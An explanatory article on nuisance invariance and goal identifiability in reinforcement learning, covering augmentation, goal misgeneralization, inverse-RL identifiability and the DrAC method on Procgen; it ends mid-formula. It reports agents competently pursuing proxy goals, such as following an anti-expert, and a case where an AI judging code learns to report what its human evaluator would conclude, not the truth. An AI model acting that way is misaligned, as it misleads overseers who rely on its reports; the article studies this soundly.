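# Nuisance Invariance and Goal Identifiability in Reinforcement Learning

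## Features a policy should ignore and features that define its task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers usually train the agent in one set of situations, often simulated, and then use it in others. This can go wrong in two different ways. A change that is irrelevant to the task, such as a new background behind the same maze, may disrupt the agent's behavior. Or the agent may cope with the change but pursue a goal its designers never wanted, because that goal earned just as much reward during training as the intended one.

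An agent has *nuisance invariance* if its behaviour stays the same when irrelevant features of its surroundings vary. Designers can often supply this, since they tend to know which features are irrelevant. *Goal identifiability* is the condition that the training evidence rules out every goal that would diverge from the intended one after deployment. An agent that completely ignores backgrounds and lighting may still have learned the wrong goal.

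### Policies, levels and contexts

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, which is its view of the environment's full condition, or state. It then chooses an action using its policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions. The environment moves to a new state, and the reward function, which encodes the goal, returns a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards in one run, or episode. Later rewards are usually given slightly less weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

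Most modern test environments are families of levels, where a level is one concrete instance, such as a maze layout with its objects in place. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues describe such families as contextual Markov decision processes in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The contextual version adds a context, which stays constant for the whole episode and can be thought of as the random seed or list of settings from which a simulator builds the level. The context can affect the starting state, the transition rule, the reward and the function that turns states into observations. Two levels may therefore differ in layout,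 physics, what earns reward, or only in how they look.

Training and deployment are then two distributions over contexts. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels, the standard protocol trains a policy on 200 seeds and tests it on the full range. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments of this kind. The starting state varies in 42 of them, the observation in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19, and none varies only the reward. Part of their explanation is that redrawing a scene or rearranging its objects is easy, whereas a designer who varies the reward must also indicate to the policy which goal currently applies.

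### A test for a feature

A feature of a level is a nuisance feature if changing it, with the rest of the level held fixed, never changes the optimal action in any state. A feature is goal-defining if changing it in this way changes the optimal action in some state because the reward depends on the feature.

The idea goes back to Irpan and Song (2019), who argued in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a benchmark should admit a single policy that is optimal in all of its training and test levels. Randomizing textures satisfies this principle because changing the pattern on the scenery does not change the best action. Varying gravity can violate it. Many simulated robots observe only the positions and velocities of their joints, so a policy that receives only the current observation cannot distinguish low gravity from high gravity, even though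 the best movement differs between them.

The test also needs its second half because of gravity, which changes the optimal action but not the reward function. Gravity is therefore neither a nuisance nor a feature that defines the goal. *Focus On What Matters* (2024) similarly divides the contents of an image in a task where a robot arm has to reach a red target. It calls the arm "control-relevant" because the agent's actions move it directly, and it calls the arm and the target together "reward-relevant". The colours and textures of the background are neither.

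Whether a feature is a nuisance depends on the task. Suppose a machine sorts parcels into two bins and can see each parcel's tape and weigh it on a scale. In one warehouse, heavy parcels go left and light ones go right. A heavy parcel belongs on the left whether its tape is red or blue, so the tape is a nuisance feature. In another warehouse, red tape marks goods for export, which go left whatever they weigh, and everything else goes right. Changing the tape from red to blue now means the parcel belongs on the right. Only the reward differs between the two warehouses, so an engineer could not work out which features to discard by studying the images alone.

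The problem gets worse if every heavy parcel in training has red tape and every light one has blue. The reward functions for sorting by weight and sorting by tape colour then give the same reward on every training parcel. If the designer wants parcels sorted by weight, sorting by tape colour is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that calls for the same or nearly the same behaviour during training.

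### Altering the observation and altering the level

Engineers have two broad ways of adding variety to training, and they draw their information from different places.

In *observation augmentation*, the designer alters the agent's input and keeps the original action, value or reward as the training target. Typical alterations are small shifts, rotations and changes of colour. As *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, such methods add a penalty whenever the network's outputs for the original and the altered input disagree. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) gives the condition under which this is legitimate. Write Q(s, a) for the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. A transformation f, with adjustable settings ν, is optimality-invariant if

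Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a)

for every state, every action and every setting. Shifting the image by a few pixels is the paper's example. Because all the shifted copies share one true value, averaging over them gives a steadier estimate of that value, and the agent learns from fewer interactions.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of contexts, requiring that the transformation change the observation but preserve the underlying state. The designer asserts that this condition holds, and the learning algorithm does not check it. Randomly recolouring the tape is sound in the warehouse that sorts by weight, but in the export warehouse the same code would pair a picture of blue tape with the answer for red and train the machine to ignore tape colour, the only feature it needs.

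*Structural randomization* changes the level itself. The designer moves the walls, the objects or the other characters, the agent acts in the new level, and the reward function scores the result anew. Here nobody has to know the right action in advance. What the designer does need is a simulator that can build the level and a reward function that is still correct inside it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, adopt both as explicit assumptions, and concede that in practice a reward function may be wrong in just such unusual corners. (The common term "domain randomization" blurs the distinction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use it for training on levels drawn from a fixed distribution, Irpan and Song for overlaying textures.)

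Varying the level is not enough by itself. A thousand new conveyor layouts would not teach the parcel machine whether tape or weight matters if heavy parcels kept arriving with red tape. Training needs a distinguishing level, such as one with a light parcel that has red tape. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal.

### The sphere-visiting agent

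*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind agent that can fail in both ways. The agent is meant to pick up a skill by watching another player in a simulated landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a random cyclic order of the spheres and hides it from the agent. The agent earns +1 for entering the next sphere in that order, in either direction, and −1 for entering a wrong one. The first sphere it enters in an episode always earns +1, and re-entering the sphere it just visited earns nothing. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

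During training, a scripted partner visits the spheres in the correct order and drops out of the episode at random moments. The agent earns no reward for following the partner, though an auxiliary training signal pushes the network to predict where the partner is. Following is an easy way to discover the order. When Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the partner from training entirely, the agent learned to avoid the spheres.

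In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) flipped the trained agent's observations vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The landscape, the spheres and the reward had not changed, so the best route was still the same. This is a *capability failure*, meaning that the agent no longer does anything competent.

In another test, the agent's partner was an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong next sphere. The agent crossed the terrain as skilfully as before, but it followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere and accumulated negative reward. Over 100 episodes with five spheres, it scored far worse than a random policy. An agent that stands still or wanders usually ends with a score of 0 or 1 in this environment, so a large negative score requires good navigation.

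The partner's route is a difficult case for the test. It never enters the reward, and it would be a nuisance feature for an agent that already knew the order. But this agent does not know the order, and the route is evidence of it. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, supports this point with a short argument. If the agent saw the complete state and stored a separate value for each one, the partner's behaviour would be irrelevant to its choices, and reinforcement learning could not produce imitation. A designer who scrambled the partner's movements as "noise" would therefore destroy the agent's best source of information. The agent should have learned to follow the partner for as long as following earns reward. It could have learned this because its observation includes its own past reward.

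What it lacked was a reason to learn the condition. It had met only near-perfect experts in training, as *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges, and it would even repeat a wrong route after the partner had left. With an expert on the field, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" recommend almost the same path. (Almost, because the scripted partner walks to the centre of each sphere when touching the edge is enough.)

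*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally treats the exact version of this situation. Two goals are ambiguous on a set of training environments if they have the same optimal policies in each of them. An agent that capably pursues the unintended goal everywhere is then also optimal for the intended goal in training. A training method that may return any agent that capably optimises the intended goal in training may therefore return this one, which will do badly wherever the goals diverge. The proof shows only that this can happen. How likely it is depends on the method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well.

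### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Following the anti-expert is an instance of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent trained with correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting. The correct reward distinguishes this from misspecification, in which the goal that developers or users supply is itself an imperfect proxy for what they want (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

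Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as a policy getting low reward in a new environment while its behaviour remains goal-directed. Their best-known example is an agent that learned to reach a coin at the end of a level and still ran to the end when the coin was elsewhere. To test whether behaviour is goal-directed, they compare how probable the agent's observed paths are, on average, if it is optimising some reward function and if it is executing some fixed policy with no aim. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the average probability is higher under the first assumption.

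In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach particular objects, then offered each agent pairs of objects in combinations it had not met. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting. At least in these small mazes, agents act on fairly consistent preferences outside their training distribution, even though nothing in the training objective requires them to.

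Shah and colleagues set three conditions for goal misgeneralization. In the new setting, the model must be capable of the intended task, fail to accomplish it, and accomplish some other task instead. "Capable" means that the model could learn to perform the intended task well with little further tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. They do not require any internal representation of a goal. Their definition covers every kind of learning system, while Langosco and colleagues confine theirs to reinforcement learning, but the capability requirement is the more consequential difference. If the scale in the parcel warehouse breaks and the machine keeps sorting flawlessly by tape, Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low, but Shah and colleagues' does not, because the machine cannot read the weights and no quick tuning would let it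 sort by them.

That extra condition is hard to verify for the sphere-visiting agent. When its partner is an anti-expert, the intended behaviour is to stop following the partner and find the order by exploring, but *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the agent cannot solve the task without a partner. Shah and colleagues argue that the agent can see its reward, so noticing the mistake is "straightforward in principle". Bhoopchand and colleagues provide some indirect support for this view. In a small, empty world with four spheres, they observed a related agent learn to follow, then to remember the route, and finally to test orders on its own. A little tuning might therefore have been enough, though the related agent had an easier task and a full course of training. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, low reward and purposeful navigation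 suffice, so the extra condition does not need to be verified.

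## A worked example: three candidate goals in a corridor

An agent moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right. It starts in cell 4 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Cell 7 contains both a coin and a painted door. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The episode ends when the agent reaches either end of the corridor. The discount factor is 0.9, so the discounted reward shrinks by a tenth for every step after the first.

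The policies "go right", "go to the door" and "go to the coin" all take the agent through cells 5 and 6 to cell 7, where it picks up the coin on its third step. Each earns a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, and no policy can earn more, because the coin is three steps away. If the designer wants the agent to fetch coins, the first two policies pursue proxy goals. More episodes in the same corridor would not distinguish them from the third, since all three would earn 0.81 every time.

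### Editing the picture

The designer might try to break the tie by augmentation, starting from the recorded image of the first step, in which the agent stands in cell 4 and the best action is "right".

The simplest edit recolours the floor and walls at random and keeps the action unchanged. The coin and the door are still in cell 7, so all three policies still choose "right", and the edited copy doesn't distinguish between them. Recolouring is meant to help the agent handle new colours, and it may still do that.

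A larger edit mirrors the image and swaps the actions "left" and "right". The coin and the door now appear in cell 1, and the target action is "left". "Go right" chooses the wrong action, so the mirrored copy rules it out. The coin and the door still share a cell, so the copy doesn't distinguish between those two goals. Mirroring goes slightly beyond observation augmentation because it also changes the target, but it does so by a fixed rule that the designer wrote down, and it requires no new episode. If the designer forgot to swap the actions, the copy would show the coin and the door on the left with the target "right", and only "go right" would fit.

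Mirroring also assumes that the reward stays the same under reflection. *Reflex* (2026) explains that a symmetry of this kind is a transformation of states and actions that preserves both the dynamics and the rewards. The corridor meets this condition if the reward comes from reaching the coin. If it came from reaching the right-hand end, whatever lay there, the left-hand end would wrongly become the goal in the mirrored copy. Many robot tasks meet the condition. *MirrorDuo* (2026) mirrors a robot's camera images, recorded pose and actions together, and the resulting policies work in mirrored set-ups with little or no extra data from the opposite side.

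To separate the door from the coin, the designer can move the door from cell 7 to cell 2 and keep "right" as the target action. "Go to the door" now chooses "left", which doesn't match the target. "Go right" still matches, but the mirrored copy has already excluded it, so the two edits together leave only "go to the coin".

| Training example | Coin | Door | Target | "Go right" | "Go to the door" | "Go to the coin" |
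|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | cell 7 | cell 7 | right | right | right | right |
| Recoloured | cell 7 | cell 7 | right | right | right | right |
| Mirrored, actions swapped | cell 1 | cell 1 | left | **right** | left | left |
| Door pasted into cell 2 | cell 7 | cell 2 | right | right | **left** | right |

*Bold marks an action that conflicts with the target.*

The augmentation identifies the coin as the goal only because the designer kept the old action in the pasted copy, which assumes that the door is irrelevant. If the door were the intended goal and the coin were decoration, the recorded images, actions and rewards would be exactly the same. The same edit would then pair a door on the left with the action "right", and together with the mirrored copy it would teach the agent to fetch coins. A designer who wanted the agent to go to the door would have to move the coin instead,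 and nothing in the recordings shows which of the two objects to move.

### Who supplies the label

An augmented copy keeps its original label (its training target) only because the designer believes the edit makes no difference, so the copy adds that belief to the training data. When a level is changed, the reward function computes a new score for it, which provides new evidence about the goal.

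Whether a changed situation helps tell the candidate goals apart depends on whether the reward function scores it, and the agent does not always have to act again for that. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) compares several ways of making new training data from old. Visual augmentation changes textures, lighting or camera positions that the designer knows have no effect on the physical state. Goal relabelling treats a recorded episode as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal, which normally requires knowing how the reward depends on the goal. In the corridor, the designer could edit the record of the walk from cell 4 to cell 7 so that the coin was in cell 2. The walk would have gone the same way, but the reward function now returns 0. The edited record therefore counts as evidence against the door being the goal, even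 though the agent did not act again.

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) describes the same contrast for image classifiers. If cows in the training photographs always stand on grass and camels on sand, a classifier may learn the landscape instead of the animal. The direct remedy is to intervene in the world, for example by moving a cow to a desert. Augmentation can replace this intervention if editing the picture gives the same result as changing the landscape and taking a new photograph. Ilse and colleagues note that practitioners usually cannot validate this assumption in real applications, and that an edit may also damage the features that define the animal.

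When the designer's belief is correct, augmentation alone can be enough. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) proves, for one class of causal structures, that training on every possible label-preserving edit yields the best predictor among those that ignore the irrelevant factors. It also warns that ready-made edits can fail to preserve the label if they are chosen without considering the application.

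A recent robotics system illustrates how much such a belief can be worth. In Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentron*, a language model turns the written description of a task into instructions for an image-segmentation model, which marks the objects that matter. The software leaves those objects and the robot untouched, repaints the surroundings or the table, and keeps the recorded actions. The tasks were putting a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and placing a flower in a vase. When repainted copies replaced half of the real demonstrations, success with unfamiliar objects lying around rose from 18.0% to 45.3%, over 150 attempts for each figure. (There was only one training run per task and recipe, so some of the difference could be luck.)

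Tandon and colleagues also tried crudely corrupting the image everywhere outside the protected regions. In a longer training run, this gave 52.0% success with unfamiliar objects, close to the 53.3% of an older method that generates realistic scenery. Augmentron reached 66.0%, with 50% more data. Marking what must stay the same seems to account for a good part of the benefit, and this marking depends on the goal. Given the description "fetch the coin", such a system would protect the coin and could paint over the door. Given "go to the door", it would do the opposite.

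Ilse and colleagues propose a procedure for using data to choose the edits instead. It trains a classifier to predict which source, or domain, an image came from, then selects the edits that make this prediction hardest. But someone has to provide images from several labelled domains and a list of candidate edits, and a single corridor layout provides only one domain, so the classifier would have nothing to distinguish.

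*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (2023), which trains networks to imitate classical algorithms, suggests a check that needs no such prior knowledge. The check randomly alters a copy of the input, runs the real algorithm on it, and keeps the copy only if the algorithm's next step is unchanged. In the corridor, we would paste the door somewhere in a copy of the input, compute the best action under the reward function, and discard the copy if that action has changed. If the door were the goal, this check would reject the copy. The check takes a lot of computation, and it works because it gets the best action from the reward function.

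The reward function is also the designer's belief, but a belief about what the designer wants is easier to get right than a label, which is a belief about what the agent should do. If an edit painted a pit into cell 5, "right" might become the wrong action even though the goal had not changed. A reward function and a simulator would handle the pit even if nobody had anticipated it.

The same holds for proxy goals nobody has thought of. A designer would paste the door elsewhere only if they suspected it was a proxy goal, but shuffling all the objects in the level also separates the coin from unsuspected proxies, such as a stain on the floor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accordingly do not assume that the designer knows the proxy goal in advance. A designer could get a similar effect by protecting only the coin and scrambling everything else in the picture, but that would be another way of writing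 down the reward function.

### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Suppose the designer now changes the corridor itself. In 2% of levels the coin is in cell 2, and the door stays in cell 7. The coin policy needs only two steps in these levels and earns 0.9. The door policy walks to cell 7, where the episode ends, and earns nothing. "Go right" does the same. The average returns are

coin policy: 0.98 × 0.81 + 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 0.812

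door policy: 0.98 × 0.81 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.794

The changed levels break the tie without requiring the designer to declare anything irrelevant. A training method that always found the policy with the highest average return would choose the coin policy, however rare the changed levels were. That policy loses no return in the ordinary levels, so nothing offsets its advantage in the changed ones. Over 100,000 episodes, the agent would encounter about 2,000 levels in which the difference matters.

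However, real training methods only approximate the best policy, and the door policy's return is 0.018 below the optimum, about 2% of the achievable return. A method that stops within 0.02 of the optimum could therefore settle on the door policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for cases where distinguishing levels are rare. In their experiments, the share of such levels that was enough to prevent this differed about tenfold between mazes.

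Exploration also matters. Early in training, when the agent moves at random, it reaches a coin in cell 2 before the far end of the corridor in three out of five attempts. Once it has settled on going right and steps left only 1% of the time, it does this about once in 10,000 attempts. Only one level in fifty has the coin there, so it would collect that coin about twice in a million episodes. It would still earn nothing for walking to the door in such a level, which signals that something is wrong, but it would rarely discover what to do instead. A small gap can therefore decide the outcome if the agent encounters it early, but may not if the agent encounters it late. Which habit forms first depends partly on inductive bias.

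### Representational and experimental unidentifiability

Researchers studied the same kind of tie earlier in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a learner watches an agent behave optimally and tries to infer its reward function, but many reward functions usually fit the behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons for this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

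*Representational unidentifiability* comes from the way people write rewards down. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states represent the same preferences on different scales. A constant reward is a special case because it makes every policy optimal, so no observation can prove that an agent is not indifferent. Amin and Singh regard this kind of ambiguity as unavoidable but superficial. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. For any agent that is not indifferent, they require the learner only to find a reward function equivalent to the agent's.

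*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when reward functions that are not equivalent explain the behaviour equally well in the environments observed so far. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path through a maze to a location x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, but the agent would behave the same way if a second location y, on one of the shortest paths, carried a smaller reward. Moving the walls distinguishes these possibilities. In one layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows that y is rewarding and also gives information about the relative size of the two rewards.

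If the experimenter can choose any transition rule on a fixed set of d states, a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε) is enough to determine the reward to within ε, after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. The procedure has two stages:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner state. Its choice reveals which of the two it likes at least as much. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.
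2. **Measure the states in between.** In each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjusting α by repeated halving locates the point of indifference, and with it the reward. Again one environment serves all the states.

In the corridor, each state has to record the positions of the agent, the coin and the door, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 states. If a state recorded only the agent's cell, a reward for reaching the coin in cell 7 would be the same function as a reward for reaching the door in cell 7. Finding the best state takes about 9 environments, finding the worst takes another 9, and measuring the rewards of the rest to within 0.01 takes about 7, for a total of about 25. One environment is enough to tell whether the goal is the coin or the door, provided the agent can choose between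 them.

An experimenter with this much freedom could make the agent jump between arbitrary states, and Amin and Singh call the assumption unrealistic. They also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one cell has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. Their best estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5 for at least one cell. They prove that when the choice of environments is restricted, repeatedly picking the most informative one performs nearly as well as the best possible strategy.

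A follow-up paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), considers a learner that doesn't choose its tasks. Identification is then no longer guaranteed, because the same task might repeat forever, but in that case the learner can copy the demonstration. The paper gives an algorithm whose number of serious mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), whatever the order of the tasks. The tie in the corridor is equally harmless if the coin and the door stay together after deployment.

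A later paper, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), offers a more practical way to choose environments. It assumes an expert whose choices are slightly random, with better actions more likely. Earlier studies had shown that, for such an expert, demonstrations under two sufficiently different transition rules can resolve the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues select from a fixed list of rules, first trying each in turn and then requesting demonstrations where they expect to learn most. This needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. They also show mathematically that some changes to the reward have no effect on the expert's behaviour under a given transition rule, so no number of demonstrations under that rule can detect them.

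These guarantees weaken when the fit is only approximate. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a case with two experts in suitably different environments. Both experts are nearly optimal under a reward function that is the exact negative of the true one, but a policy trained on that reward performs poorly in a new environment. The 2% corridor has the same weakness, because a wrong goal there also comes close enough to the optimum to be accepted.

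### Learning from reward instead of demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues note that a problem similar to unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning can occur in ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the agent receives the true reward. Representational unidentifiability does not matter here, however, because the units of the reward do not affect what the agent should do, and a single reward of 1 in a corridor with no other rewards shows that the reward is not constant.

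Experimental unidentifiability carries over, but in a narrower form. An agent that learns from reward can learn things that an observer of optimal behaviour cannot. In the maze with locations x and y, it would discover the smaller reward by walking over y, without needing a second maze. In the corridor, however, the coin and the door are in the same cell, so even an agent that tried every action in every cell would see the same rewards whichever of them was the goal. For the goal to stay unidentifiable to an agent that sees its rewards, the two features must coincide wherever it can collect a reward.

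The remedy, a level in which the candidate goals require different behaviour, also carries over, but the figure of log(d/ε) does not. That figure applies to a learner that sees complete optimal policies and tracks every reward function still consistent with them, so one contrary observation eliminates a candidate permanently. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning does not track candidates this way. Its parameters shift a little after each batch of episodes, so one level with the coin in cell 2 may leave its behaviour unchanged.

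Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful after training, with the trained agent as the expert. A researcher can test which goal the agent has learned by putting it in a corridor with the coin on the left and the door on the right, and watching where it goes.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

The coin and door goals have the same optimal policies in every training condition, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls *goal-environment ambiguity*. This ambiguity becomes dangerous if the goals also diverge substantially, meaning that in some other condition every optimal policy for the unintended goal performs very badly on the intended one.

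Moving the coin to cell 2 creates such a condition, because an agent that heads for the door then earns 0 when it could have earned 0.9. The paper's impossibility result implies that a training method that can return any agent optimal in training may return this one.

The definition requires the candidate goals to agree in every training condition, however rarely it occurs. Adding a single level with the coin in cell 2 therefore removes the ambiguity, even if training hardly ever draws that level. So the result applies to the original corridor but not to the 2% version, where the danger comes from approximate optimisation.

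The paper focuses mainly on a case where adding such levels is much harder. Suppose an AI system learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using feedback from a human engineer. If the engineer is right about every training example, "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different reports on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. But if the developers add such code to the training set, the same engineer has to score it and would miss the flaws.

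The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, this can make matters worse. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training reproduces the evaluator's judgement instead of giving its own best guess. In the corridor, this would be like a faulty sensor that gives reward at the door whenever the coin is in cell 2. Moving the coin would still break the tie, but in favour of the door.

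## Changing backgrounds in Procgen: augmentation where it works

Observation augmentation works when the designer is right about what is irrelevant, which is easy to judge for the backgrounds in Procgen. Their colours and patterns vary from level to level, and some contain trees or planets that an agent could mistake for objects in the game, but they never affect the rules or the reward. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of knowledge in a method called data-regularized actor-critic (DrAC), which penalizes an agent for behaving differently after an edit that should make no difference.

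### How DrAC uses an altered image

An actor-critic algorithm trains two functions together. The actor is the policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a when the agent receives image s. The critic, V(s), estimates the expected return from s. DrAC builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

For these two functions, a transformation f with settings ν is optimality-invariant if

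V(s) = V(f(s, ν)) and π(a|s) = π(a|f(s, ν))

for every image, action and setting. This carries the earlier condition on Q(s, a) over to the actor and the critic. Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody knows the optimal policy during training, so the algorithm can only favour policies that treat the original and the edited image alike.

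The obvious way to do so is to feed edited images straight into PPO, as an earlier method called RAD does. Raileanu and colleagues argue that this gives a wrong estimate of the policy-gradient objective, the quantity PPO tries to increase. PPO collects experience with an old policy and uses it to improve a new one. For each action taken, it estimates the advantage Â(s, a), meaning how much better that action is than the policy's average. It then averages

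[π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] × Â(s, a)

over the actions that the old policy took. The ratio corrects for the fact that the old policy did the choosing, so an action that the new policy would take twice as often counts double. Before the first update the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1.

RAD puts π_new(a|f(s)) on top of the fraction instead. Suppose the agent goes right with probability 0.8 when it receives the original image, but only 0.2 when it receives a recoloured copy. Let the advantage be 1 for going right and −4 for going left, so that the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. With the original image on top, the estimate before any update is 0, as it should be. With the recoloured image, the ratios are 0.25 for right and 4 for left, and the estimate becomes

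0.8 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 × (−4) = −3.

The policy hasn't changed at all, yet the estimate has dropped by 3. For some transformations the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

Using the recoloured image in the denominator as well would not fix this, because the old policy chose its actions from the original image. Raileanu and colleagues point out that the environment defines rewards and transitions only for real observations, so the agent could not have acted in an edited image and received rewards there.

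DrAC therefore leaves PPO's objective alone and uses the edited images only in two penalties:

G_π = KL[π(a|s) | π(a|f(s, ν))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s, ν)))²

J_DrAC = J_PPO − α_r (G_π + G_V)

- J_PPO is the ordinary objective, computed from original images. It contains the policy-gradient estimate, a term for the critic's prediction error and a small bonus for varied behaviour. Reward enters the formula only here.
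- G_π is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. For each action, it multiplies the original probability by the logarithm of the original probability over the altered one, then adds up the results. It is 0 if the edit changes nothing, and about 0.83 in the example above.
- G_V is the squared difference between the critic's two estimates.
- α_r sets the weight of the penalties. Raileanu and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 1 and settled on 0.1.

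During training, the network's outputs for the original image serve as fixed targets, and the penalties adjust the network only through its outputs for the edited image. A policy that did the same thing in every situation would score zero on G_π, so the agent needs J_PPO to learn to play well.

The flaw in RAD shows up in practice, though not everywhere. On three games, Raileanu and colleagues tried converting images to greyscale and passing them through a random filter (random convolution), both of which change colours drastically. With these edits, RAD did much worse than plain PPO, while DrAC matched or beat PPO. But when both methods used the best edit for each game, RAD was 31% better than PPO on test levels and DrAC was 38% better. Hu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In a related family of algorithms, training directly on altered images also makes the policy invariant, provided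 the critic is already invariant.

### Results on sixteen games

Raileanu and colleagues followed the standard Procgen protocol, with 200 training levels for each of the 16 games, and repeated every run with 10 random seeds. They chose from eight transformations: cropping, greyscale, two ways of blanking out a patch, flipping, rotating, random convolution and colour jitter. The table gives the average return over all games, with PPO's score in each game set to 100.

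| Method | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no augmentation | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RAD, best edit for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC, best edit for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| DrAC with the policy penalty only | 117.7 | 126.6 |
| DrAC with the value penalty only | 108.2 | 115.4 |
| DrAC, edit drawn at random each time | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| DrAC, edit chosen by a bandit | 118.9 | 139.7 |

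The bandit version (explained below) was about 19% better than PPO in training and 40% better in testing. A few games account for much of this, as the median improvement was only 2% in training and 18.5% in testing. In BigFish the test score rose from 4.0 to 9.7, while in CoinRun it stayed at 8.5. Combining the bandit version with a method that picks the training levels the agent can learn most from raised the average gain to 76%, which suggests that editing images and choosing levels help in different ways.

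Test levels have new layouts as well as new backgrounds, and cropping, which barely changes the background, was the best edit in about half of the games. The return alone therefore doesn't show that the agents had learned to ignore backgrounds. To test this, Raileanu and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in images from training levels with ones from another game and compared the agent's action probabilities before and after. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for the bandit version of DrAC. A value of 0 would mean that the background made no difference, so by this measure the bandit version was about a third less sensitive to backgrounds than PPO.

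*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026), a recent audit of Procgen research, suggests reading the percentages with some care. It reports the scores of an agent that acts at random, which few studies do. In the game Heist, that score was 3.15. PPO's test score for Heist in the 2020 experiments was 2.4 and the bandit version's was 4.0, a gain of two thirds over a baseline that may have been no better than chance. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different levels and code. Keshari also found that scores can depend heavily on how the agent picks its actions at test time. In Miner, agents averaged 5.93 when they drew actions from their learned probabilities, but 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. The code for DrAC draws from the probabilities, and Keshari does not claim that any published score is wrong.

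### Choosing an augmentation by its return

No edit was best in every game, and looks were a poor guide. Ninja and Jumper resemble each other, but colour jitter worked best in the first and random convolution in the second. Raileanu and colleagues therefore treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Before each update, the algorithm picks the edit f with the highest value of

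Q(f) + c √(log t / N(f)).

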